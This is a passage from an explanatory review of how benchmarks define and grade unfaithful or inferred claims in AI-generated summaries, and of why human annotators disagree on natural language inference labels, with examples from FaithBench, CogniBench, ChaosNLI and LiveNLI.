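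Knowledge of language is also hard to separate from knowledge of the world. Tay gave Google's NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions from uploaded documents, a sentence about when Lee Kuan Yew became prime minister of Singapore. One version said he took office on 1 January 1959, and Tay asked whether he was born after 2 January 1959. Answering requires only one more fact, that people are born before they take office. NotebookLM failed the question in early 2025, although OpenAI's GPT-4o answered it correctly.

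A grader should accept the answer "no" here, but the answer's label under Ding and colleagues' scheme depends on whether being already born is part of what "prime minister" means or a separate fact about prime ministers. If it is part of the meaning, the answer is Implicitly-Supported and counts as faithful. Otherwise it is Out-Dependent. The distinction matters little when every reader knows the fact, but more in specialist fields. Tay points out that something obvious to an expert may be new to everyone else, so a doctor may treat a claim as part of what a medical term means while a patient thinks it needs a reference.

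### Benign and questionable claims

Another approach is to ask how a reader would receive a borderline claim. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two labels for such claims. A "benign" claim is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, so a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. A "questionable" claim is one that people would classify differently. *FaithBench* labels all other hallucinations "unwanted".

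They applied these labels to 750 summaries, one by each of ten models for each of 75 passages. They deliberately made the set hard by choosing passages on which automatic detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the doubtful parts, and each summary received the worst label given to any of its parts.

The ranking of the models, all now old, depended on which labels counted as failures. When only unwanted claims counted, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place, with failures in 48% of its summaries. When questionable and benign claims counted too, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh. GPT-4o came first under the narrower count but fell behind its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, under the broader one. A developer choosing between these models would have needed to know which count a leaderboard used.

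The labels were hard to apply consistently. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.749 on the consistent and unwanted classes. It fell to 0.679 when benign became a third class, and to 0.582 when benign claims counted as consistent and questionable became the third class. Bao and colleagues take the drop as evidence that borderline cases are subjective. They also admit that agreement on the benign and questionable labels is low and that the field needs a better taxonomy.

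Ding and colleagues put the trouble down to vague definitions. They took their documents from FaithBench, and in relabelling the summaries they found several cases that they considered mistakes:

- A passage mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary gives the year as 2014. All the FaithBench annotators had accepted this as consistent. Ding and colleagues label it Out-Dependent, because a reader has to know when the 46th prize was awarded.
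- In a report on a Russian jet that Turkey shot down, Turkey insists that the jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary takes this to mean Syrian airspace. The annotators had all called this unwanted. Ding and colleagues call it Ambiguous, because "its" could refer to either country.
- An article on the Masters mentions that the day's five holes-in-one equalled a record. The summary credits the record to one golfer, who scored two of them. Of four annotators, one had called this benign and two had called it questionable. Ding and colleagues label it Fabricated.

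The golf example is the most damaging because the summary misstates the article, and no outside knowledge or difference of taste makes it right. The charge of vagueness seems largely fair. "Benign" combines three kinds of support with a guess about what readers like. It also counts claims that follow logically from the source as hallucinations, though most other schemes would accept them. Annotators have to predict how other annotators would vote in order to use "questionable".

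Ding and colleagues' own labels are not always clear either. One summary states that the last explosion at a chemical plant was in July 2013. They label this claim Out-Dependent because a reader would need outside knowledge to tell whether that explosion was the most recent. But their definition requires outside facts to entail the claim, and their reason doesn't show that they do, since a reader would need the same knowledge if the claim were false.

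Bao and colleagues' pilot study also supports the objection to the generic hearer. Their annotators struggled with summaries that used European sports terms, so the team removed such samples. This probably improved the measured agreement, but it excluded cases where readers' knowledge differs.

FaithBench does have the advantage that annotators can label a claim benign on the basis of common sense, so one who found "their son" harmless would have a label for it. RAGTruth, an earlier collection of AI answers, has a similar tag for unsupported information that may be true. Tay reports two of its examples, the name of a local officer and the claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. The tag groups a name that someone could look up with a guess based on what most restaurants do.

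### Guesses from circumstantial evidence

The term "circumstantial inference" comes from Ferracane and colleagues, who used GPT-4's summary of Greg and Betsy's chat as their opening example. They had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarise everyday conversations from the SAMSum Corpus and from DialogSum, a collection of real spoken dialogues. Two fact-checkers with training in linguistics marked each part of a summary that lacked evidence or distorted the conversation. An expert linguist on the research team then sorted the marked parts by type of error.

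For comparison, Ferracane and colleagues sorted the errors in summaries by BART, a smaller model trained specifically to summarise such conversations. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, but only 1% of BART's. More than half of BART's errors were logical errors, such as wrong verbs and misplaced negations.

All three models are long out of date, so the figures don't measure how often current models guess. They do show a change in the kind of error graders faced. BART's errors came mostly from misunderstanding the conversation, while many of the newer models' errors came from reading more into it than anyone had said.

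Both percentages are shares of errors, so they don't show how many summaries contained a guess. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error of any type. Differences in annotation may also explain part of the gap. Earlier teams marked the errors in BART's summaries using their own instructions, and if they didn't mark plausible guesses as errors, Ferracane and colleagues would have had few to classify. But a difference of 38 to 1 is probably too large for annotation alone to explain.

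Because of this gap, comparisons between old and new models depend on how strictly the grader treats circumstantial inferences. A grader who accepted all of them would stop counting more than a third of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca but almost none of BART's. A strict grader could therefore understate how much the newer models had improved.

Ferracane and colleagues put errors involving real-world facts in a separate category. In one example, a speaker who says "I will vote for Biden anyway" is summarized as planning to vote for "Joe Biden". The first name is missing from the conversation, but anyone can supply it, unlike the missing fact about Johnny.

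Ferracane and colleagues count circumstantial inferences as errors, but they use Grice's principle to argue that some are reasonable in everyday conversation. They apply it to a second conversation, in which Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton "their daughter", which Ferracane and colleagues find plausible.

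This second inference is much weaker than the first. In Greg and Betsy's chat, "honey" is part of the evidence that the speakers are a couple, but here the same word is supposed to show that they are parent and child. Peyton could just as well be Cameron's partner. The Gricean argument fits both readings, because partners don't tell each other that they are partners either.

The support has to come from something else in the text. For Johnny, there is the shared kindergarten run, while for Peyton there is only a term of affection and a request for a video game. Both claims are "circumstantial inferences", but that category describes the kind of evidence a claim has, not how good the evidence is. A grader could therefore reasonably accept "their son" for Johnny and reject "their daughter" for Peyton.

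Instructions for AI graders often use a single phrase to define which inferences are acceptable. Zhang and colleagues told their AI judges to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails each factual claim in it, and to reject it when in doubt. *FaithLens* (2025), a study of how to detect and explain unfaithful claims, uses a more lenient standard, under which the document should "strongly" imply a statement but need not support it explicitly. "Their son" fails under Zhang and colleagues' wording and probably passes under that of *FaithLens*. Neither wording accounts for the consequences of a wrong guess.

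### Three tests from the law of evidence

*CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts legal rules for circumstantial evidence to grade AI answers. With this kind of evidence, a court has to infer something the witness did not observe directly. For example, a witness who saw passengers come into the subway with wet umbrellas gives circumstantial evidence that it rained, while one who walked through the rain gives direct evidence.

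They first separate statements that restate the source from what they call cognitive statements, which infer, explain or evaluate. An annotator then puts each cognitive statement through three tests, in order, and stops at the first one it fails:

1. **Rational.** The statement is reasonable to believe, even if nothing in the source directly supports it. A statement that fails is "misleading".
2. **Grounded.** The statement follows logically and reasonably from what the source contains. A statement that passes only the first test is "speculative".
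3. **Unequivocal.** No other reasonable conclusion is available, and the statement is free of subjective judgment. A statement that passes the first two tests but not this one is "reliable", and one that passes all three is "unequivocal".

The last test comes from *R v Villaroman*, a 2016 ruling of the Supreme Court of Canada. A court can convict on circumstantial evidence only if guilt is the only reasonable inference from the proven facts.

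In one annotated example, the source reports that a university hockey team has won eight national championships, and the answer claims that this success attracts top players. The claim is plausible, but it is speculative because the source contains nothing about recruitment. Another source describes a shop that sells mostly alcohol and admits only people who are over 21 or with an adult over 25. The claim that this policy helps keep its products from underage customers is unequivocal. A third answer calls a highway through several communities "important", which is reliable rather than unequivocal because importance is a matter of opinion.

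Tang and colleagues propose that the test should be stricter when the stakes are higher. A fictional character that people chat with for entertainment needs only to be rational, while an assistant that answers from web pages should be at least grounded. A system that acts as a doctor, judge or trader should make only unequivocal statements. This turns Ferracane and colleagues' remark about diabetes into a rule, under which a medical system could not infer the diagnosis from talk of blood sugar if another explanation were reasonable, no matter how probable diabetes was.

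The choice of test has a large effect on the results. In the human-annotated part of CogniBench, 62.2% of cognitive statements were speculative and 2.6% were misleading. Tang and colleagues count both as hallucinations, which gives a rate of 64.8%, compared with 13.9% for statements that restate the source. But they also consider speculative statements acceptable for a fictional character. The hallucination rate for cognitive statements would therefore be 2.6% under the test for characters and 64.8% or higher under the test for doctors. These rates are out of date because the answers came mainly from a 2023 version of GPT-4, but the difference between them is due to the test, since the statements are the same.

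Taking the tests in order also seems to make annotators more consistent. They agreed on 96.19% of labels when they worked through the sequence, compared with 91.51% when they chose directly among the four labels. Queries and corrections per 500 statements fell from 25 to 13. The agreement figures are raw percentages, not corrected for chance, so they cannot be compared with the alpha values for FaithBench. The annotators had also trained on the standard and passed a test before they started. High agreement is valuable because it shows that people can learn to apply the tests in the same way, but it doesn't show that the tests draw the line in the right place.

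The third test is less clear than its legal model. In court, the issue is whether another explanation fits the facts, but Tang and colleagues' examples of reliable statements fail the test because they contain an evaluative word or a subjective judgment. "Their son" contains no opinion but has a rival explanation, the nephew. It should pass the first two tests because of the specific evidence in the chat and fail the third because of the nephew, which makes it "reliable" and acceptable from an ordinary assistant.

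Tying the test to the type of product is also difficult. The same assistant might summarise Greg and Betsy's chat for a friend, who would lose nothing if Johnny turned out to be a nephew, or for a kindergarten that has to know who may collect him. The stakes depend on what the reader does with the answer, which a benchmark's designers usually can't know. A developer could also keep the same test and penalise failures more heavily when mistakes would be serious.

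Tang and colleagues built their scheme on general conversations about Wikipedia articles, and they accept that medicine and finance would need expert annotators and more detailed categories. So they haven't yet tried the strictest test in the fields they recommend it for. They offer the legal comparison only as a way to organise judgments, since the law itself varies between countries.

### "Their son" under each definition

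Ding and colleagues' scheme has no label for a probable inference. The messages neither entail nor rule out that Johnny is the couple's son, and outside knowledge doesn't settle it, so the claim that he is meets all three conditions for Fabricated. A claim that Betsy was a dentist, for which the chat contains no evidence, would meet them too.

The same is true of any circumstantial inference that outside facts do not settle. By definition, the source leaves open the possibility that the inference is false, and if outside facts do too, the label is Fabricated. VeriGray's figure of 11% for Fabricated sentences can therefore include conclusions that Havaldar and colleagues would treat as implied entailments, Bao and colleagues would call benign, and Tang and colleagues would call reliable. The percentage alone doesn't show how many of those sentences were reasonable guesses.

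The scheme also favours guesses about famous people. If a model correctly guesses from an article that a boy is a politician's son, an annotator can probably find a page that confirms it, so the guess becomes Out-Dependent. An equally good and correct guess about a patient or customer stays Fabricated because no public page mentions the family. Many documents people give to AI models, such as emails and meeting minutes, are about private people.

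There are still good reasons to use the strict definition. Some users want no guesses at all, and annotators who check only for entailment don't have to estimate probabilities. But "fabricated" suggests that the model had no grounds for the claim, and the model did have some grounds in Johnny's case.

Only Ferracane and colleagues gave a verdict on "their son" themselves. The other verdicts below come from applying each definition or instruction to the chat.

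| Definition or instruction | Verdict on "their son" | Reason | Origin of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical entailment | Not supported | Johnny could be a nephew | Inferred from the definition |
| Dagan and colleagues | Probably supported | Most readers would infer it | Inferred from the definition |
| Korman and colleagues | Probably supported | The chat contains specific evidence, though a grader could compare it to the raffle | Inferred from the definition |
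| Zaenen and colleagues | Not supported | The chat doesn't entail, presuppose or implicate it | Inferred from the definition |
| Havaldar and colleagues | Neutral by their definition, implied entailment by the standard of their examples | It is likely but not definitely correct | Inferred from the definition and examples |
| FACTS Grounding instructions | Probably not supported | The evidence is not indisputable | Inferred from the instructions |
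| GRACE | Probably not supported | It is not a valid deduction | Inferred from the definition |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Undecided | It depends on the hearer and the chosen level of confidence | Inferred from the definition |
| *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* | Fabricated | Neither the chat nor outside facts entail it or rule it out | Inferred from the definition |
| Bao and colleagues | Benign or questionable | Common sense supports it, but readers may disagree | Inferred from the definition |
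| Ferracane and colleagues | Circumstantial inference, which they count as an error but consider plausible | It has circumstantial but not direct evidence | The paper's own |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not faithful | Support is indirect, and doubt counts against it | Inferred from the instructions |
| *FaithLens* | Probably supported | The chat arguably implies it strongly | Inferred from the instructions |
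| Tang and colleagues | Reliable | It is rational and grounded, but another explanation is possible | Inferred from the definition |

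## Why careful readers disagree about the same inference

If two people disagree about whether the chat supports "their son", one of them may have skimmed the messages or clicked the wrong button. Such mistakes go in different directions, so a grader could cancel them out by asking more people. But both people may have read the chat carefully and still disagree, which researchers call human label variation. In that case, asking more people gives a better estimate of how many hold each view but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

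### One camp of opinion or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement about inferences is just noise. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five NLI datasets, with no sentence longer than 20 words, and showed each pair to 50 people recruited online. Raters assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was to be true. The ends of the slider meant definitely false and definitely true, and the middle meant that the first sentence left the question open. They dropped raters who had rated too few pairs or whose answers bore little relation to other people's, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 usable ratings each. They also rescaled each person's ratings so that people who stayed near the middle of the slider could be compared with people who favored the ends.

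If people see the same answer and differ only through slips, their ratings should pile up around one point and thin out on both sides, in a bell curve. A harder pair may produce a wider curve, but it still has one peak. If readers form two camps, the ratings pile up around two points, and the average lands between them, where hardly anyone put the slider. A mixture model describes such ratings by adding several bell curves together:

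$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

$x$ is a rating, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the centre and spread of curve $k$, and the weight $w_k$ is the share of ratings it accounts for. When $K = 1$, the mixture is a single bell curve.

Adding curves nearly always improves the fit to the ratings used for fitting, because the extra curves can match chance variation in those ratings. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore held back ten ratings for each pair, fitted a single curve and a mixture of curves to the rest, and checked which gave the ten ratings a higher probability. If three people had created a second peak by misreading a sentence, ten other people would be unlikely to misread it in the same way, so the mixture would predict their ratings badly. If the peak came from a group that really judged the pair differently, some of the ten would probably belong to that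 group.

For most pairs, the mixture predicted the held-back ratings no better than the single curve, so readers shared one answer. But where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. In 20% of the pairs, a second curve had a weight above 0.2. Few pairs had more than two substantial curves.

A mixture can use two curves with the same centre, a narrow one for steady raters and a wide one for erratic raters, so a second curve does not always mean a second opinion. The 20% figure counts curves by their weight, not by how far apart they are, so it may include some of these pairs. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's examples have clearly separate peaks, and the disagreements are easy to identify. Readers disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and about whether "confess that" presupposes what follows it, as "forgot that" does.

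The probabilities from an NLI classifier did not reflect these splits. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, on each dataset and looked only at pairs where it chose the same label as most people. Even on those pairs, its probabilities differed from the share of people who chose each label by far more than random variation would explain. A probability of 0.6 from such a classifier therefore does not mean that 60% of readers would accept the claim.

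### Whether more context helps

Readers might disagree because isolated sentences leave out details, which each reader fills in differently. In that case, showing them more of the text would bring them into agreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested this. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word with a related one, such as "boating" with "picnicking". Raters saw the two words alone, the two full sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the altered sentence.

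People disagreed more when they saw more context. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. When people saw only the words, most agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they saw a paragraph about boating on a particular canal and what people do on the water, the larger group decided that it contradicted the claim, and a smaller group thought it left the question open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people who see little context fall back on the same default reading. With more context, people guess at what the writer meant and how the world works, and they have no shared convention for doing so.

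The researchers call the experiment exploratory, mainly because a paragraph takes more effort to read, and tired raters give scattered answers even if they don't really disagree. To check for this, they measured how much better the mixture predicted held-back ratings than the single curve did. Random carelessness should widen the spread of ratings but not divide them into separate groups. The mixture's advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but did not change significantly for paragraphs, where it was 0.22. The increase in variance from sentences to paragraphs could therefore be mostly due to fatigue. This step is the most relevant to someone grading against a long document, and the experiment doesn't show that real disagreement grows there. It does show that reading a paragraph did not bring the readers closer to agreement.

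A recent experiment with photographs had a similar result. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 pairs of photo captions and claims from SNLI, all of which the dataset labels as claims the caption leaves open. Five people judged each claim from the caption and later from the photograph. The majority label changed for about half of the claims, but disagreement didn't decrease overall. Average entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as the votes spread out, went from 0.47 to 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Disagreement fell for 63 claims and rose for 85.

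People may agree more easily that a caption leaves a question open when it doesn't mention the subject at all, whereas a photograph gives them something to interpret. The photograph replaced the caption in this experiment, so it doesn't directly test the effect of adding text. Still, both experiments are evidence against the idea that readers disagree only because they have too little information.

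### One hundred labels per pair

Most NLI datasets have at most five labels per pair, which is too few to tell an annotator's mistake from real disagreement. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. To keep out careless workers, they required applicants to pass a test of five easy questions, which about 40% failed. They also mixed easy questions with known answers into the work and blocked anyone who got more than a quarter of them wrong.

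Two SNLI pairs show why the extra labels were worth collecting. In both, the original annotators had voted three to two that the text entails the claim.

- A woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that the text leaves this open.
- A person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them, and the claim is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50.

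Adding more annotators settled the question about the headphones, reversing the dataset's answer, but left the one about the parachute unsettled. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs that Nie and colleagues relabelled, so some of the old labels depended on who happened to vote.

To test whether the remaining splits were stable, Nie and colleagues recruited another 100 people for a sample of 200 pairs from each dataset. The new panel divided in nearly the same proportions as the old one. The average distance between the two panels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. The best model they tested was 0.22 away from the human proportions on SNLI. On MNLI, no model came closer to the human proportions than a guess that gave each label one third.

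When readers are split almost evenly, a few votes can change the majority label even if the proportions stay about the same. The second panel's majority label matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI sample but only 86% of the MNLI sample. A new group of 100 people would therefore change the majority label on about one in seven of these disputed MNLI pairs.

ChaosNLI also shows that readers don't treat all unstated conclusions alike. In one pair, a man sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and the claim is that Adrin was preparing to fire them. Like the claim about the headphones, this one goes beyond the wording and relies on what people usually do. But 94 of 100 annotators accepted it, while 93 withheld judgment about the music under the same instructions. Readers can agree almost unanimously on whether to accept a circumstantial inference, so a grader can't assume that all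 such inferences are matters of taste.

Models were more accurate when people agreed on the label. Nie and colleagues sorted the pairs by human agreement and measured how often each model chose the majority label. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where some models did no better than always choosing the most common label. These models dated from 2020 or earlier, but Riedler and colleagues tested 13 recent open models that accept both text and images and found that they, too, were most accurate when people were unanimous or nearly so.

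When people split almost evenly on a pair, accuracy measures little more than whether the model guessed which side was slightly larger. Nie and colleagues question whether improvement on such pairs is worth pursuing. They propose scoring models on how well they predict the whole distribution of human answers.

### Between people or within each person

The same 60–40 vote among a hundred readers can arise in two ways. Sixty may be sure that the text supports the claim while forty are sure that it doesn't, or all hundred may be unsure and choose almost by chance.

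In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe present LiveNLI, a dataset they built to find out why annotators choose the labels they do. Forty-eight native English speakers labelled 122 pairs from MNLI, with at least ten people per pair. Annotators could choose more than one label if they felt uncertain, and they had to explain every label they chose. Earlier datasets had often asked people to explain a label that someone else had picked.

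*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, an early version of the work, reports that annotators chose a single label in 83% of responses and chose entailment or contradiction in 53% of all responses. Jiang and colleagues conclude that much of the variation comes from differences between people, since most annotators expressed a clear judgment.

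The 83% probably overstates how sure people were. Choosing a second label meant writing a longer explanation for the same pay, and one of the three labels was that the claim "can be either true or false", so people could express doubt with a single label. But Riedler and colleagues asked about confidence directly and also found that people were fairly sure, even about claims that divided them. For claims based on the caption, average confidence on a scale from 1 to 6 was 5.39 when all five annotators agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two.

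The explanations also show that little of the variation came from carelessness. Jiang and colleagues found only six responses, on three of the pairs, in which the annotator had misread a sentence. They had included 12 pairs on which all five original annotators agreed, to catch inattentive workers, but people gave different labels to these pairs too, for good reasons. In one pair, the text says that the original wax models of the river gods are on display in a museum, and the claim is that thousands of people come to see them. Most annotators pointed out that the text doesn't mention visitor numbers. Others reasoned that museums draw crowds, or that a museum could hardly stay open without thousands of visitors.

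Some people seem to lean one way consistently. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations in LiveNLI and a similar dataset, VariErr, by the kind of reasoning annotators used. They compared four people from each dataset who had labelled many of the same pairs. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. One VariErr annotator justified 44% of their labels by pointing out that the text didn't mention something. The share of VariErr labels that left the question open ranged from 44% for one annotator to nearly 60% for another.

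Eight people are too few to show how common such habits are, but the differences resemble those between a strict and a lenient grader. Someone who looks for a mention in the text will tend to reject "their son", while someone who reasons from how families usually work will tend to accept it. People who chose the same label for a pair often had different reasons, though two people who used the same kind of reasoning were likely to choose the same label. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats these habits as stable enough for a model to learn and describes an attempt to reproduce the labels and explanations of particular annotators.

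*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, expresses the idea in a formula. The answer that person $i$ intends to give for item $j$ is

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation of the item and $\delta_{ij}$ is that person's own departure from it. Momentary slips come on top of this. Asking the same person again would help to remove the slips but would leave $\delta_{ij}$ in place.

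### What readers disagree about

Before LiveNLI, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI for *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*. They sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories, and a pair could belong to several. The last column below shows how often at least 80 of the 100 annotators still chose the same label for pairs in each category.

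| Likely cause of disagreement | Pairs | Share with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is likely but not certain | 165 | 13% |
| A word or phrase has an unclear meaning | 124 | 18% |
| Two phrases may or may not refer to the same thing | 75 | 15% |
| The claim adds a minor detail | 51 | 25% |
| The claim depends on an implicature | 24 | 13% |
| The text or claim has typos or is a fragment | 22 | 23% |
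| The claim is a question | 15 | 20% |
| The claim concerns something the text presupposes | 12 | 0% |
| The claim is true at one time but not another | 12 | 25% |
| The claim repeats many of the text's words | 8 | 0% |

Readers disagreed most often because they set different thresholds for "likely". In one pair, someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods again. The claim is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 accepted this and 35 thought the text left it open. Readers know that a nod usually means agreement, but they differ over whether "usually" is enough. The disagreement over "their son" seems to have the same cause, because nobody is confused about what the phrase means.

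Instructions can change how sure a reader must be to accept an inference. Nie and colleagues asked whether a claim was "definitely correct", while Jiang and colleagues asked whether it was "most likely to be true". Someone who thinks Sir James probably agrees could fairly answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

Readers also differ in their background assumptions. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the text describes an author who begins with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the claim to be judged is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator called the claim false, reasoning that people who write about a subject usually know enough to have realistic ideas about it. Others left the question open because they saw no assessment of the hunches in the text. The eight annotators compared were split evenly between the two answers.

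Ambiguity leads readers to disagree, and each side may be quite certain. In one pair, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough and that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Three of the five original annotators thought this supports the claim that the place doesn't hold many people, and two thought it contradicts the claim. Forty thousand is a small crowd for a big stadium but a lot of people to have in one place, and the speaker doesn't say which comparison they mean.

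Readers differ over how far to go beyond the literal meaning when a text contains an implicature. One text says that Egypt's souvenir shops sell cheap papyrus, but that "some of the most authentic" is sold at the Pharaonic Village in Cairo. Five annotators originally judged the claim that authentic papyrus is available only there. Three labelled it a contradiction, since "some" suggests "not all", which would make the claim false. The other two left the question open, which is also reasonable because a speaker can always take back an implicature.

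Readers sometimes accept claims that add small details to the text. When a text reported that 58% of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the claim added "said the report", only 3 of 100 annotators objected, though the text mentions no report. When a claim changed "current history" to "current American history", 32 accepted it. Only 7 accepted a claim that windsurfing equipment is available for hire in Tel Aviv "all year round" when the text didn't mention the season. Jiang and de Marneffe think that people overlook an addition more easily when it is not the main point of the sentence. They warn that this is a problem for anyone who uses such labels to judge summaries, because the added detail is invented even if readers overlook it.

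In LiveNLI, annotators sometimes disagreed because they were answering different questions about the same sentence, a cause that the ten categories had missed. One claim was that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits due to his stance on air strikes. Some annotators considered whether the following was large, and others whether his stance was the reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found this cause in 28 of their 122 pairs, making it the third most frequent.

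Annotators also chose the same label for different reasons in about 13% of the pairs. In one pair, a speaker says they are sick of winter, and the claim is that they are sick of summer. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text is about winter, and another because anyone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Agreement on a label can therefore hide differences in reasoning that would lead to different labels for a slightly different claim.

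Jiang and colleagues assigned causes of disagreement based on the annotators' own explanations, and these often differed from the causes linguists had assigned to the same pairs (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.30). The counts in the table are therefore best read as informed guesses about what divides readers. Still, unlikely-but-possible alternatives and unclear words were among the most frequent causes in both studies.

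### Ambiguity and grammar as predictors

If ambiguity causes disagreement, a system could look for it before judging the claim, as Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) propose in *From Disagreement to Understanding*. Their system would first detect whether the text or claim is ambiguous and identify the type of ambiguity. It would then write out each possible reading and judge each one separately. For example, "John likes Mary" and "John doesn't know Mary" can both be true if Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from a distance. The system would consider this reading as well as the one most people would choose, in which the two sentences contradict each other.

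This approach would suit the stadium example, where a grader could write out both comparisons and get a clear answer for each. It is less suited to Sir James's nod. Jayaweera and Dorr count likely but uncertain inferences as a form of ambiguity, but rewriting the text can't resolve them, because readers already agree on what it means. The same is true of "their son". The approach may also matter less for AI answers than for NLI datasets, since Ding and colleagues found very few Ambiguous sentences in VeriGray. Jayaweera and Dorr have not yet built the system, and they know of no dataset labeled by type of ambiguity that could train it.

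Readers may also disagree because some of them lose track of how logical words such as "not", "every" and "most" affect which substitutions are safe. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", so replacing "dogs" with a more general word keeps the sentence true. "No dogs bark" entails "No puppies bark", but not "No animals bark", so there the replacement has to be more specific. With "most", replacing "dogs" with either a more general or a more specific word can make a true sentence false.

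In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tested whether people disagree more about claims containing words that reverse or block the usual direction of inference. Choi used a program to sort the claims in ChaosNLI's 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs by whether they contained them. Those with such words attracted slightly more disagreement on average. But Choi checked 300 claims by hand and found that the program's mistakes could, in the worst case, account for most of the difference.

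Logical structure explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in disagreement, so it was a weak predictor of which individual claims annotators would dispute. Given one pair with above-average disagreement and one with below-average disagreement, a model that used only logical structure would identify the more disputed pair about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The reasons annotators gave also didn't differ detectably between the two groups of claims.

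ChaosNLI contains only pairs that had already divided annotators, so logical words might explain more of the disagreement in an ordinary sample. The program also looked for particular words without analyzing how they combine. But the small figures fit the explanation studies, in which annotators seldom gave logical conflict as their reason. Rules about negation and quantifiers would help graders with some claims, but most disputes would remain.

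### From sentence pairs to long answers

Some differences between grading an AI answer and labelling short pairs make disagreement less of a problem. NLI annotators choose among three labels, whereas a grader often needs to decide only whether the claim passes. Jiang and de Marneffe identified 604 ChaosNLI pairs on which no label received 60 of the 100 votes. For 205 of these, the only labels with at least 20 votes were neutral and contradiction. A grader who accepts only supported claims would reject the claim under either label, so about a third of the 604 disagreements would not affect the score.

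Readers can also use a full document to work out what an isolated sentence leaves unclear, such as whom a pronoun refers to or when something happened. And ordinary answers probably contain fewer disputed claims than these datasets do. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose disputed pairs, as did Jiang and colleagues. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did not, but their pairs came from datasets that researchers had built to test inference. In VeriGray, by contrast, the source explicitly supported most of the sentences, so readers had less to disagree about. After training, Rashkin and colleagues' raters also agreed fairly well about real answers, which suggests that clear guidelines reduce disagreement.

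Long sources can also make graders disagree, because graders have to find the relevant passages before judging them, and one may miss evidence that another finds. They may also disagree about which passages matter. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) presents two collections of disagreements about how parts of a text relate to each other, and lists readers' sense of which passages are more important as one of the causes. Neither problem is likely with sentences of at most 20 words.

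Splitting an answer into claims also changes the disagreement. It should help with a sentence like the one about Stephanopoulos, because the size of his following and the reason for it become separate claims. But it turns minor details into main points. In "their son Johnny", the relationship is an aside in a sentence about who will pick the boy up, much like "said the report". After splitting, the grader sees "Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son" and has to judge that claim on its own. If Jiang and de Marneffe are right about why readers overlook additions, more people would reject the separate claim than would object to the phrase in the summary, but none of these experiments tested this.

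Even a low rate of disputed claims can affect many answers, because each answer contains several claims. If readers disagree about 5% of claims, and the claims are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one disputed claim. At the 20% rate that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found for sentence pairs, the chance would be 89%. When a single rejected claim fails the whole answer, one disputed claim is enough to make the result depend on who grades it.

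## Turning many human judgments into one label

Most benchmarks need one verdict per claim as an answer key. When annotators disagree, the designers apply a rule that turns the votes into a single verdict, which researchers call the gold label. The choice of rule makes a benchmark stricter or more lenient, even when the votes are the same.

Suppose 60% of readers accept that the chat supports "their son", and a benchmark asks three readers picked at random. If $p$ is the share of readers who accept the claim, the probability that at least two of the three accept it is

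$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.216 + 0.432 \approx 0.65$$

The probability that all three accept it is $p^3 \approx 0.22$. The claim therefore usually passes if the designers use a majority vote and usually fails if they require unanimity.

| Share of readers who accept the claim | Majority of three | All of three | Majority of five | All of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
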